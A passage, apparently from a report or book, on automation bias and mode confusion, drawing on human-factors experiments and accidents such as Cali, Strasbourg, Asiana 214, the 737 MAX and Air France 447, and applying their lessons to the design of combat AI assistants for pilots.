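Users therefore gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid on ordinary events and about six fewer on events where it failed. If an error on a failed event does about 1.8 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one (11.18 ÷ 6.19), the advantage disappears. We can't determine this from the experiment, because errors in it had no consequences.

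The participants relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They estimated that it announced 81 per cent of events, when the true figure was 94 per cent, and they underrated its instructions almost as much. Skitka found that people who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The participants answered these questions after the experiment, so some may have been describing what they had just noticed themselves doing.

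University students pressing buttons differ greatly from airline captains, and six events per person give a coarse measure. But researchers have found the same pattern in medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed medicines with correct, incorrect or no computer support. In simple cases, correct support cut omission errors by 38.3 per cent compared with no support, and incorrect support raised them by 33.3 per cent. The students accepted false alerts 65.8 per cent of the time.

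### Not looking, or looking and not believing

People who obey a wrong instruction may not have looked at the other evidence, or they may have looked and given it too little weight. Designers need to know which, because making the evidence easier to see helps only if people hadn't looked at it.

Skitka tried to separate the two by showing people all of the evidence. In one questionnaire, 70 students imagined that they were flying a twin-engined airliner, heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students then chose between the engines 18 times. The stated reliabilities of the computer and the gauges varied, and the airport was either near or far.

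Scores ranged from −1 (always siding with the gauges) to +1 (always siding with the computer), and the average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, most students followed it, and when the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference. Skitka concluded that people who know the gauge readings do not discount them. On this account, people make commission errors for much the same reason as omission errors, because they don't look at the gauges.

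In two more questionnaires, about a car and a nuclear power station, students again showed no general preference for the computer, but they did prefer action. In the nuclear version, one source indicated that an emergency shutdown was needed and the other that all was well. The students tended to side with whichever source indicated a shutdown, whether it was the computer (an average of 0.36) or the gauges (−0.38). The preference was stronger when wrongly doing nothing could release radioactivity. This may partly explain why pilots obey a false fire warning, since the warning calls for action and normal gauge readings don't.

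Questionnaires of this kind lack most of what makes a cockpit difficult. The students had no competing task and no time limit, and the experimenter had told them exactly how reliable each source was. The finding that people weigh evidence sensibly under those conditions does not show that they do so in flight.

There is also contrary evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

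A failure to look is an unlikely explanation, because a radiologist cannot rate a mammogram without looking at it. The AI's suggestion must have changed how the radiologists interpreted the image. In later experiments with automated aids, some people looked at the contrary evidence and discounted it, while others looked at it without taking it in. Skitka's account is therefore probably right about some commission errors and wrong about others. The radiologists' results also weaken the objection that only students make these errors. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the most experienced readers were wrong about more than half of the mammograms for which the AI's suggestion was wrong.

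### What reduces the errors

In the 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, holding pilots accountable for their decisions had no significant effect on their performance. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers found that pilots who reported feeling accountable had double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract in NASA's records, reports the same association among students.

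This does not show that a sense of accountability prevents errors. Conscientious people may both feel accountable and check more, or people who have just checked carefully may describe themselves as accountable. Either way, an airline can't assign the feeling to its pilots, and the accountability that Mosier and colleagues assigned to pilots in their study did not reduce errors.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether a second crew member also helps. Skitka gives the figures in the NASA report. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons. The other helped to monitor while solving two-digit multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The task and the aid were similar to those before, with six unannounced events and six wrong instructions.

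Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31 per cent) and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions (54 per cent). If two people each missed 31 per cent of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10 per cent of the time (0.31 × 0.31), so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six events. A comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals would probably have shown a gap that large, so the members of a pair were not acting as independent checks. Either each left the monitoring to the other, or both left it to the aid.

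The student study could have missed a smaller benefit, and its pairs had just met and lacked an airline crew's practised procedures for checking each other. Skitka reports that a parallel study of professional crews at NASA also found automation bias in pairs. That study had no solo pilots for comparison, so it shows that two pilots can still be biased, but not whether they do better than one.

The crew experiment also varied what participants were told and what their screens showed. Some participants were told that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others were told that they must. A third group was told to verify everything and also learned about omission and commission errors, by name, and how to avoid them. For half of the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with each instruction.

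The prompt had no effect, and telling people to verify did not significantly help. Those who had learned about the errors obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. They still obeyed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, within an hour or so of being warned about exactly this mistake. The experiment did not test whether the benefit would last for months.

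Nothing in the experiment reduced omission errors. This makes sense if the aid's instructions also remind participants to check them. A trained participant who sees "press gauge 2" has a cue to recall the warning and look at gauge 2. When the aid is silent, the participant has to keep looking without a cue.

Letting people experience the aid's errors in training seems more promising than telling them about the errors. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in recruitment, cites earlier research in which users who had experienced system errors during training later checked more. This is consistent with the effect of variable reliability on complacency. More checking should reduce both omission and commission errors, though how much depends on whether people believe what the check shows them.

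Displays that explain the automation have done less well. *Transparent systems, opaque results* tested an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or to the right. Participants followed its advice 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong, so they could tell good advice from bad to some extent. On the eight trials with wrong advice, participants followed it more often with a more transparent version of the aid (60.6 per cent) than with the ordinary version (51.3 per cent), though the difference was not statistically significant.

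Designers could also withhold the aid's answer until the person has formed a view. Dzindolet and colleagues compared two sets of experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs shown for about three-quarters of a second. In one set, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. They were wrong 27 per cent of the time when the aid was wrong, and 13 per cent when it was right. In the other set, students answered before seeing the aid's answer. They later chose whether to be paid for their own accuracy or the aid's, and 81 per cent of those who had learned that the aid was far better still chose their own.

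Dzindolet and colleagues took this as evidence that the order of presentation turns over-reliance into algorithm aversion, the rejection of sound automated advice in favour of one's own judgment. The evidence is indirect, since one set of experiments measured errors on each photograph and the other measured a single bet at the end. The 27 per cent figure is also a poor measure of bias, because many of these errors are closer to bad luck than to commission errors. A sensible person who had barely glimpsed the photograph would follow a 90 per cent reliable aid, and would then be wrong whenever it was. The photograph had gone by the time the verdict appeared, so participants could check the verdict only against a brief memory.

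### The wrong beacon at Cali

In December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, was descending through a mountain valley towards Cali in Colombia. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, the crew wanted to fly towards a radio beacon near Cali and typed part of its code into the flight management computer. The database held two beacons with very similar codes, one near Cali, ahead of the aircraft, and one at Bogotá, behind it. The computer listed the matching beacons with Bogotá's first. The crew selected the first entry, which Dzindolet and colleagues describe as an "overlearned behavior". The aircraft began to turn towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain.

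Writers on automation often treat this selection as a commission error, and it fits part of the definition well because evidence against it was available. The crew knew roughly where Cali was, and the moving map should have shown the new route leading back the way they had come. Comparing the two would have taken a few seconds.

The other part of the definition, which requires a wrong automated instruction, is harder to apply. The crew chose the Bogotá beacon from a list the computer offered, and the autopilot carried out their choice correctly. On a strict reading, the computer gave no wrong instruction, and the error belongs to the wider category of automation bias, because the crew relied on an entry's place at the top of the list instead of finding out which beacon it was. On a looser reading, a default that people nearly always accept works as an instruction, whatever its designers intended.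 The looser reading seems more useful for design, because a list that puts the wrong beacon first and a message that recommends it encourage the same mistake and require the same check.

Once the aircraft had begun to turn, the crew had a problem that the computer did not flag, because it detected no fault. If they let the turn continue because they had received no warning, they also made an omission error. One keystroke could thus lead to both errors in succession, and a check at either point might have broken the sequence.

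The checking condition explains why the habit was easy to acquire. If the first entry is nearly always right, p, the chance of an error, is tiny. On most flights L, the loss from an error, is small too, since a turn towards the wrong beacon in open sky wastes some fuel and inconveniences a controller. In a mountain valley, L is the loss of the aircraft, so a habit that was reasonable over flat country became dangerous, even though the screen looked no different.

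### An unflagged track and a decoy

Suppose a combat AI assistant reports a group of five hostile aircraft. A sixth is flying low and well apart from the others. The pilot's own radar display shows its position and course, but the assistant has not flagged it as a threat. The pilot focuses on the five and does not react to the sixth until it fires.

This is an omission error if the pilot would have noticed the sixth track without the assistant. If the radar had not detected the aircraft, the pilot had nothing to respond to, and better monitoring would have made no difference. The pilot may also have seen the track and assumed it was harmless because the assistant had not flagged it. That is still an omission error, but looking more often would not prevent it.

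The student experiments suggest that warning pilots about this error will do little to prevent it. A better approach might be for the assistant to announce what it has left out, for example "five hostile, one unidentified". That would give the pilot a reason to look at the sixth track, instead of relying on uncued vigilance, which none of the measures in the crew experiment improved. This approach would fail for tracks the assistant had wrongly classed as harmless.

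Suppose the assistant labels a decoy as an enemy fighter and cues the pilot to fire. The decoy is a small drone that returns a radar signal like a fighter's, but the pilot's infrared sensor shows a much fainter heat source than a fighter's engine. A pilot who fires without checking the infrared picture has made a commission error. So has one who sees the faint source but fires anyway, assuming the assistant must be right. If cloud blocks the infrared sensor and no other source of information is available, firing at the decoy is bad luck rather than a commission error. If the assistant had only applied the label, without cueing the pilot to fire, the strict definition would not cover the mistake, though the pilot could be relying on the label in the same way.

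The shot was a commission error, but the pilot may still have been right not to check. Suppose that one label in 20 is false and that a look at the infrared picture exposes six decoys in ten. The chance that a look prevents a mistaken shot, p × d, is then 0.05 × 0.6, or 0.03, so the look is worthwhile if firing at a decoy is more than about 33 times as bad as the delay. Firing at a decoy leaves one fewer missile for the real fighter and may give away the pilot's position, so it could easily be that much worse while the enemy is still too far away to shoot back. This is less likely once a delay of a few seconds might let the enemy fire first.

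## Mode confusion and automation surprises

A pilot who checks the automation often and refuses every bad instruction can still be wrong about what it will do next. One reason is mode confusion. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) defines a mode as a system's "manner of behavior", in effect a rule that links each input to a behaviour. When a system in mode m receives an input x, such as a number from the pilot or a speed from a sensor, it does m(x), but a pilot who thinks it is in mode n expects n(x).

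The mistake has no effect until an input arrives for which m(x) and n(x) differ, so a pilot can be wrong about the mode for an hour without harm. A pilot who identifies the mode correctly but is wrong about its rule also has an incorrect model of the machine, and that mistake can also have no effect for a long time.

An airliner is in several modes at once. Degani and colleagues describe its status as a vector, meaning a list with one entry for each subsystem. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes, according to a Boeing report quoted in *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008). If five were thrust modes, eight lateral and twelve vertical, there would be 480 combinations (5 × 8 × 12), although the software would rule out many of them.

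An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect. Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the automation is in or what that mode does. Either can occur without the other. A faulty sensor can cause behavior that surprises a pilot who understands every mode, and a crew that is confused about the mode can crash before noticing anything odd.

### An entry of 3.3 at Strasbourg

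On the evening of 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 with 96 people on board, was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The crew planned to descend from 5,000 feet at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320's autopilot, a pilot could set the descent as an angle in flight path angle mode or as a rate in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window, and a button switched between them. The window showed vertical speed in hundreds of feet per minute, so 3.3 degrees and 3,300 feet per minute looked almost the same.

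At 145 knots, an aircraft covers about 14,700 feet horizontally in a minute (145 × 6,076 ÷ 60). On a 3.3-degree path, it descends about 850 feet in that minute (14,700 × tan 3.3°). In vertical speed mode, the same two digits, 33, produce a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which at 145 knots is an angle of nearly 13 degrees.

The aircraft descended at 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountain at about 2,620 feet, killing 87 people. At that rate, the descent would have taken about 43 seconds, compared with three minutes at the 800 feet per minute that the investigators used as their reference.

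Writers on automation often present the crash as a proven case of mode confusion. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) is more cautious. The investigators drew a tree of every cause they could think of for the rate of descent, and cut off the branches that the evidence contradicted. These explanations survived:

| Explanation | The investigators' verdict |
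|---|---|
| The captain thought flight path angle mode was active | Possible, "and even probably" the cause |
| He knew vertical speed mode was active but entered the "3.3" from his briefing without thinking about the units | Possible and quite probable |
| He spun the knob roughly and forgot to refine the value | Possible, not very probable |
| He pressed the mode button, and it did not work | Possible |
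| He entered the right value, and the panel sent the autopilot a different one | Possible, not very probable |

The fourth explanation is mode confusion, even though a broken button would have caused it, because the captain would have believed a mode was active when it wasn't. The second is not strictly mode confusion, since he would have known which mode he was in. So the technical fault and the human error in the table can occur together.

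Recorded data showed that vertical speed mode was almost certainly active, but neither pilot survived to say which mode he thought was active. The planned angle and the actual rate shared the digits 33, which suggests a mode mistake, because a rough turn of the knob would have landed on that number only by chance. Base rates also favor a mode mistake over a faulty panel. From reported incidents, the investigators estimated that mode mistakes that go unnoticed for some time occur about ten times per million flying hours, whereas airlines had found one faulty panel in over a million hours. They warned that such reports always understate how often a problem occurs. They could not identify any scenario with certainty.

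Later accounts were less cautious. According to Rosenkrans, a website funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quoted the report as having "noted" the mode explanation, but in the report the same words are the first of several hypotheses.

None of the explanations accounts for the crew's failure to notice the descent. Seven weeks earlier, the same captain had seen another A320 reach 5,000 feet per minute and had overridden the autopilot, so he probably would have acted if he had noticed. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) notes that both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. Their screens had a detailed map for that task but no equivalent picture of the vertical path. The commission recommended displaying the two quantities in the window unambiguously and showing the target value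 on the primary flight display. These changes would help whichever of the two leading explanations was correct.

### What pilots know about the system

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, report three studies of how well pilots understood the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300. The first was a questionnaire sent to 887 pilots at one airline. Of the 135 who replied, 67 per cent agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 per cent that it still had modes and features they did not understand. Among pilots with less than 1,200 hours on the aircraft, 79 per cent reported surprises. Pilots who had problems to report were presumably more likely to reply, so these figures may be too high for the airline as a whole.

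In 38 reports, pilots described trouble with how the system calculated the descent path, which they could not picture and so could not anticipate. Another 28 concerned mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. The crews soon mastered the routine procedures, but even in the last sessions many could not explain why a procedure worked or adapt it to an unfamiliar situation.

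The third study tested 20 pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with the aircraft and six were finishing their training. Fewer than six had difficulty with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route, but the pilots did much worse on the unusual events.

Just before take-off, the experimenters asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the pilot must disconnect the autothrottle before pulling the thrust levers back, or it will push them forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots left out this step, and one of the four who included it did not know why it was necessary. Later, the experimenters asked how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller suddenly ordered a turn to avoid traffic. Three pilots knew all three ways, and seven knew none. When the experimenters switched off the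 radio beam that guides the descent, some pilots took several minutes to notice that the indications had disappeared, although they were looking straight at the display.

Some pilots had been unaware of these gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Routine flying rarely exposes such gaps because pilots can stick to the few modes they understand. More flying hours may therefore make pilots more confident without filling the gaps.

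The pilots described the procedure rather than carrying it out, so their answers may not match what they would actually do. Some said they would have held the levers back by hand, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the levers to move would have thought of this in time. The study also had no comparison with an older cockpit, so it shows that pilots misunderstood the automation but not that they would have flown better without it.

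Sarter and Woods group the difficulties under three questions that Earl Wiener had called the most common in glass cockpits: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? A pilot can answer the first from a good status display. To answer the other two, the pilot must also know the rule the automation follows and, for the last, what could change the mode.

### Changes the pilot did not command

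Some mode changes are planned, as when an autopilot levels off at the altitude the pilot has selected. Others protect the aircraft. On the 737-300, if a pilot in vertical speed mode selects a climb so steep that the airspeed leaves its permitted range, the autopilot switches to a mode that gives priority to speed. The rate of climb can then change sharply without further input from the pilot. Similar mode changes also affected the flight director on Air France 447, which crashed in 2009.

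A mode change can also be a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason. In 1990 an Indian Airlines A320 crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the one previously selected. The autopilot was already in the mode for levelling off, and the new target switched it to "open descent", in which the engines go to idle. Outside those 200 feet, the same action would have changed only the target altitude. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

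The pilot at Bangalore had to know a lot while turning a knob on final approach: the mode, the rule, and an invisible boundary at which the rule changed.

Outside conditions can also cause mode changes. Rosenkrans quotes a captain whose 737-700 hit the wake of another aircraft during a turn. The lateral mode changed, neither pilot noticed, and the aircraft went about 70 degrees off course before a controller intervened. The same article describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers caused vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The displays showed each change normally, but 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from the intended path.

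### Watching the labels

The mode labels on the primary flight display are supposed to prevent mode confusion, but they do not always do so. The Turkish Airlines crew at Amsterdam had the label "RETARD" in front of them for more than a minute and a half. Boeing researchers found that pilots miss 30 to 40 per cent of mode changes, even though a box appears around each new label.

That figure is less damning than it looks. Pilots expect most mode changes, so under the checking condition they have little reason to look at a label that almost always confirms what they already know. But an unexpected change produces the same small box as an expected one, so a pilot who sensibly looks less often for the harmless changes will miss the unexpected ones too.

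In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements and actions of twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour flight in a full simulator. The flight included events designed to cause trouble with the automation, and the researchers also tested the pilots' understanding of the system. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to verify a mode they had just selected, and often missed automatic mode changes.

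In other cases, pilots looked at a label and did not work out what it meant for the aircraft. A bigger or brighter box, the simplest design remedy, may attract a pilot's eyes but won't help a pilot who never learned the relevant rule. The researchers could draw this conclusion only because they had tested the pilots' knowledge separately, since eye-tracking can't show what somebody has understood. Randall Mumaw worked on both this study and the Boeing report that gave the 30 to 40 per cent figure, so the two may not be fully independent evidence.

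### Finding the mismatch before the pilot does

Formal analysis is more systematic than simulator studies, which find the problems that experimenters thought to test. An analyst describes the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, then describes the user's understanding of it in the same way. A computer runs both descriptions through every possible sequence of events and reports wherever they differ.

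Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, illustrate the approach with a car's cruise control. Its states are:

- Off. The driver controls the speed.
- On, with no speed stored. The driver still controls the speed. Pressing "set" stores the current speed and makes the system active.
- Active. The system holds the stored speed. Pressing the accelerator leads to "overridden", and braking leads to "standby".
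- Overridden. The driver is going faster than the stored speed. If the driver lifts off and the car slows to that speed, the system becomes active again by itself.
- Standby. The system remembers the stored speed but does nothing until the driver presses "resume".

Degani set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour on a slow, wet motorway. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was engaged. He lifted his foot on the exit ramp, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over and drove it into a junction, which was luckily empty.

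Suppose the driver's model has only two states, "I control the speed" and "the system controls the speed". Both descriptions start with the system on and no speed stored. Pressing "set" moves the machine to "active" and the driver's model to "the system controls the speed", so they agree. Pressing the accelerator moves them to "overridden" and "I control the speed", and they still agree. When the driver releases the accelerator and the car slows to 40, the machine returns to "active", but nothing has changed the driver's model from "I control the speed". The computer would report this pair of states as a mismatch.

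The controls looked the same whether the system was overridden or merely on, and there was no display, so even a driver who knew all five states had to remember the last few minutes to tell which of two things would happen next. Andre and Degani treat the missing information as a design flaw because they think a user should not need a perfect memory to operate the system safely.

Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed this comparison into a general method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002), the computer scientist John Rushby took a similar approach, using a program that explores all the reachable combinations of states. He applied it to a known problem with the MD-88 airliner, and it found the sequence of events that causes the problem. When the aircraft nears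 its selected altitude, the autopilot switches from climbing to a "capture" mode that levels it off. If the pilot adjusts the rate of climb at that moment, the autopilot goes back to climbing and no longer has an instruction to level off. A pilot who thinks the instruction stands until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude will be surprised when it keeps climbing.

The MD-88 problem was already known, so this was a test of the method rather than a discovery. Rosenkrans reports that in 2003 Anjali Joshi, Steven Miller and Mats Heimdahl analysed a simplified model of a regional jet's system and found hidden modes, ignored inputs and unintended side effects. This kind of analysis can show that a mismatch between the system and pilots' beliefs about it is possible, but not how often pilots will encounter one. It also depends on the analyst's guess about what pilots believe. Rushby suggested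 taking those beliefs from training materials, which also tests whether the manual is accurate.

### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines flight 214 is the clearest example of mode confusion in an accident, because the pilot flying survived. On 6 July 2013, his Boeing 777 was too high on its approach to San Francisco. To descend faster, he selected flight level change mode, which takes the aircraft to the altitude the pilots have set. They had set 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so it began to climb.

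The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In flight level change mode, this put the autothrottle into "hold", which leaves the levers where they are and does not control the speed. He told investigators that he had expected the autothrottle to add thrust before the aircraft became too slow. The speed reached the correct 137 knots at 500 feet, then fell to about 103 knots shortly before the aircraft struck the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

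The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014), in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*, gave the unintended loss of automatic speed control as part of the probable cause. The flight recorder shows what the autothrottle was doing, and the pilot explained what he had believed, so there is direct evidence for both sides of the mismatch. A pilot's account of his beliefs after a crash is imperfect evidence, but the Strasbourg investigators could not obtain one at all.

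Mode confusion explains why the engines stayed at idle, but not why three pilots in the cockpit were so slow to react to the falling speed, which was on the display throughout. The Board listed the crew's inadequate monitoring of airspeed and their late decision to abandon the landing as separate causes. It also found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had not adequately described the autothrottle's complexities. The pilot was new to the 777 and misunderstood a rule that his training had not made clear.

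### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In both accidents the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Before the first crash, Boeing had not told pilots that the function existed.

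This was plainly an automation surprise for the first crew. Whether it was also mode confusion depends on how literally one takes the definition. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from trimming the nose down, but it did not stop MCAS. The same input therefore had different effects depending on whether MCAS was active, so MCAS was a mode in the sense used here. The pilots' mental model of the aircraft did not match this behavior.

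"Mode confusion" seems a misleading term for what happened to the first MAX crew. They had no label to read and no rule to learn, so better monitoring or more study of the manual would not have corrected their model of the system. By contrast, a captain at Strasbourg could have looked at the mode label, and the Asiana pilot could in principle have learned the autothrottle's rule. "Hidden mode", the term from the 2003 analysis of the regional jet, is more accurate because it locates the fault in the design and the documentation. A formal analysis that took the MAX pilots' beliefs from the manual would have had a good chance of exposing the mismatch between those beliefs and the aircraft's behavior.

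The second accident fits even less well. By then, Boeing and the FAA had told airlines about the symptoms and what to do. The Ethiopian Airlines crew switched off the electric trim as instructed, but could not turn the tailplane by hand at the speed they had reached. They switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. By that stage, the crew's problem was more physical difficulty than misunderstanding.

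### A fighter in ground mode

Fighters have hazardous modes even without AI. On 28 January 2025, an F-35A crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. Water had contaminated the hydraulic fluid in its landing gear and frozen, according to The Aviationist's *Hydraulic Fluid Contamination and Ice Buildup Led to January F-35A Crash* (2025), which describes the Air Force's accident report. The nose wheel jammed at an angle after take-off, and the pilot stayed in the air for a conference call of about 50 minutes with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer.

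They decided that he should touch the runway and take off again to try to straighten the wheel. He did this twice without success. By the second attempt, ice had also formed in the main landing gear, and its legs did not extend fully after he took off again. Sensors in the gear use this extension to detect whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. The sensors now indicated that the aircraft was on the ground, and the flight control software switched to the rules it uses on the ground. The aircraft became uncontrollable, and the pilot ejected safely.

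A label reading "GROUND" would have shown the pilot why he had to eject, but too late for him to do anything else. The mistake, if it was one, came earlier, when the people on the call chose a second touchdown without allowing for the mode change it could cause. Lockheed Martin had warned in a 2024 maintenance newsletter that cold weather could affect these sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators thought the people on the call would probably have recommended a full landing or a controlled ejection if they had consulted the newsletter. The mode was hidden from the pilot in practice, but unlike with MCAS, the manufacturer had put the warning in writing.

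Software that uses several independent signs of flight, such as airspeed and height as well as the landing gear, would be less likely to be wrong about whether the aircraft is flying. In this accident, a group of experts with most of an hour to think overlooked a mode change, and a pilot who has to predict one alone in a few seconds is unlikely to do better.

### What counts as a mode in a combat AI assistant

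A setting in a combat AI assistant is a mode if changing it changes what the assistant does with the same input. The rules of engagement, which govern when a pilot may fire, are an example. Under the order "weapons free", pilots may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. An assistant that applies whichever order is in force would cue the pilot to fire at an unidentified aircraft under "weapons free" but not under "weapons tight".

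A pilot who thinks the setting is "tight" will take the cue to mean that the assistant has identified an enemy. If the setting is "free", the cue means only that the assistant has not identified a friend. The pilot could shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder even though the assistant had worked correctly. As with the 3.3 at Strasbourg, one signal would have two meanings. A cue that included the reason, such as "hostile, fire" or "unidentified, fire", would remove the ambiguity, so the pilot would not have to remember the setting.

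Losing a data link may or may not change the assistant's mode. The mode stays the same if the assistant applies the same rule to the remaining data, but it changes if the assistant switches to a different rule, such as continuing to show aircraft at their last predicted positions. In either case, the pilot needs to know that a report such as "single group of five" is less well supported than it was before the loss. The Gripen trials examined how well Centaur coped with such a loss, which is a separate question from whether the pilot could tell that its picture had become poorer.

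Fallback sensors raise a similar problem. An infrared sensor measures a target's direction well but its distance much less accurately than radar does. If an assistant switched from radar to infrared and kept displaying distances in the same format, it would present an estimate as though it were a measurement.

A software update changes the rule the assistant follows. A pilot who moves between two aircraft with different versions faces much the same difficulty as with modes, although the pilot cannot switch an update on and off in flight. When Sarter and Woods surveyed airline pilots, three slightly different versions of the 737's software were in use, and they received 54 reports of pilots entering data in a format that their aircraft rejected. Those pilots got an error message, but an assistant that had become slightly more likely to classify an aircraft as hostile would give no such warning.

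An assistant with three settings for the rules of engagement, a data link that is working or lost, and radar or infrared sensing has 12 possible combinations of modes (3 × 2 × 2). A pilot who also directs two uncrewed wingmen with the same settings faces 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728. Designers could cut this to 192 by making all three aircraft share one setting for the rules of engagement, but one wingman could still lose its data link while the others keep theirs. The pilot also has no colleague to read mode changes aloud. The assistant could announce them, but its announcements would compete with the radio for the pilot's attention.

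### Surprises without a change of mode

A learned system can surprise a pilot without changing modes, so better mode displays will not prevent every surprise. An autopilot follows rules that its designers wrote, usually few enough to name, whereas a neural network learns a single, very complicated rule from training. Two situations that look alike to a pilot can fall on different sides of a boundary in that rule and lead to quite different actions, with no mode change for a display to show.

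The Have Remy agent, for example, did not change mode when it made its odd left turn. A label reading "missile evasion" would have been correct throughout, but it would not have prepared the crew for the turn. The crew could have used it to answer Wiener's question about what the agent was doing, in general terms, but not his questions about why it was doing it or what it would do next.

The formal methods are also much less useful here, because they compare two short lists of states, and a network that responds to continuous streams of sensor data has no such list. Analysts can still apply them to the conventional software around the network, for example to check that it blocks cues to fire whenever the rules of engagement forbid firing, whatever the sequence of events.

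Displaying the intended action may help more than displaying the mode. Rosenkrans reports that Boeing designers proposed airliner labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN", which describe the flight path directly. A combat agent's display could show the path it plans to fly over the next few seconds. But an agent that chooses each control movement from the latest sensor data may have no plan to show, and a predicted path would be out of date as soon as a missile turned. Fixed safety limits, like those in the X-62A flights, may be more practical, because a pilot can learn what an agent is not allowed to do without predicting its next move.

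## What the loss of Air France 447 shows

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, stalled near 38,000 feet and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Automated guidance had disappeared and come back by itself with a new target, and it may have drawn the pilot further into the stall. A combat AI assistant could easily reproduce this problem. The accident is weaker evidence that airline pilots depend too much on their autopilots, though writers on automation often cite it as proof.

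Most of the evidence comes from the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents. The flight recorders lay 3,900 metres under water for almost two years but still yielded about 1,300 kinds of measurement and two hours of cockpit sound.

### From 2:10:05 to the sea

The captain had left for a rest eight minutes before the trouble began. The two copilots were cruising at 35,000 feet in cloud, with the autopilot on. The pilot flying was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while the pilot monitoring had 6,547.

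An A330 calculates its airspeed from three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes, and the three speeds began to disagree. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, setting off a loud alarm. The autothrust, Airbus's name for the autothrottle, disconnected within seconds. The pilot flying said, "I have the controls."

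The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the rule the computers use to turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks that protection, and the pilot has only a stall warning.

A gust rolled the aircraft to the right as the autopilot disconnected. The pilot corrected to the left, but he also pulled back on the stick. The blocked probes had made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, because the computers use speed to correct the altitude. AIN, an aviation news service that covered BEA's press conference, reported that this false reading probably explained his first pull. The investigators could not say why he kept pulling during the five seconds before the first stall warning.

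That warning lasted less than a second, and so did another three seconds later. At 2:10:16, 11 seconds into the emergency, the monitoring pilot said, "We've lost the speeds," and then mentioned alternate law. He was right on both points, but neither pilot began the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and the nose rose to 11 degrees. Meanwhile another alert, which warns that the aircraft has left its selected altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning.

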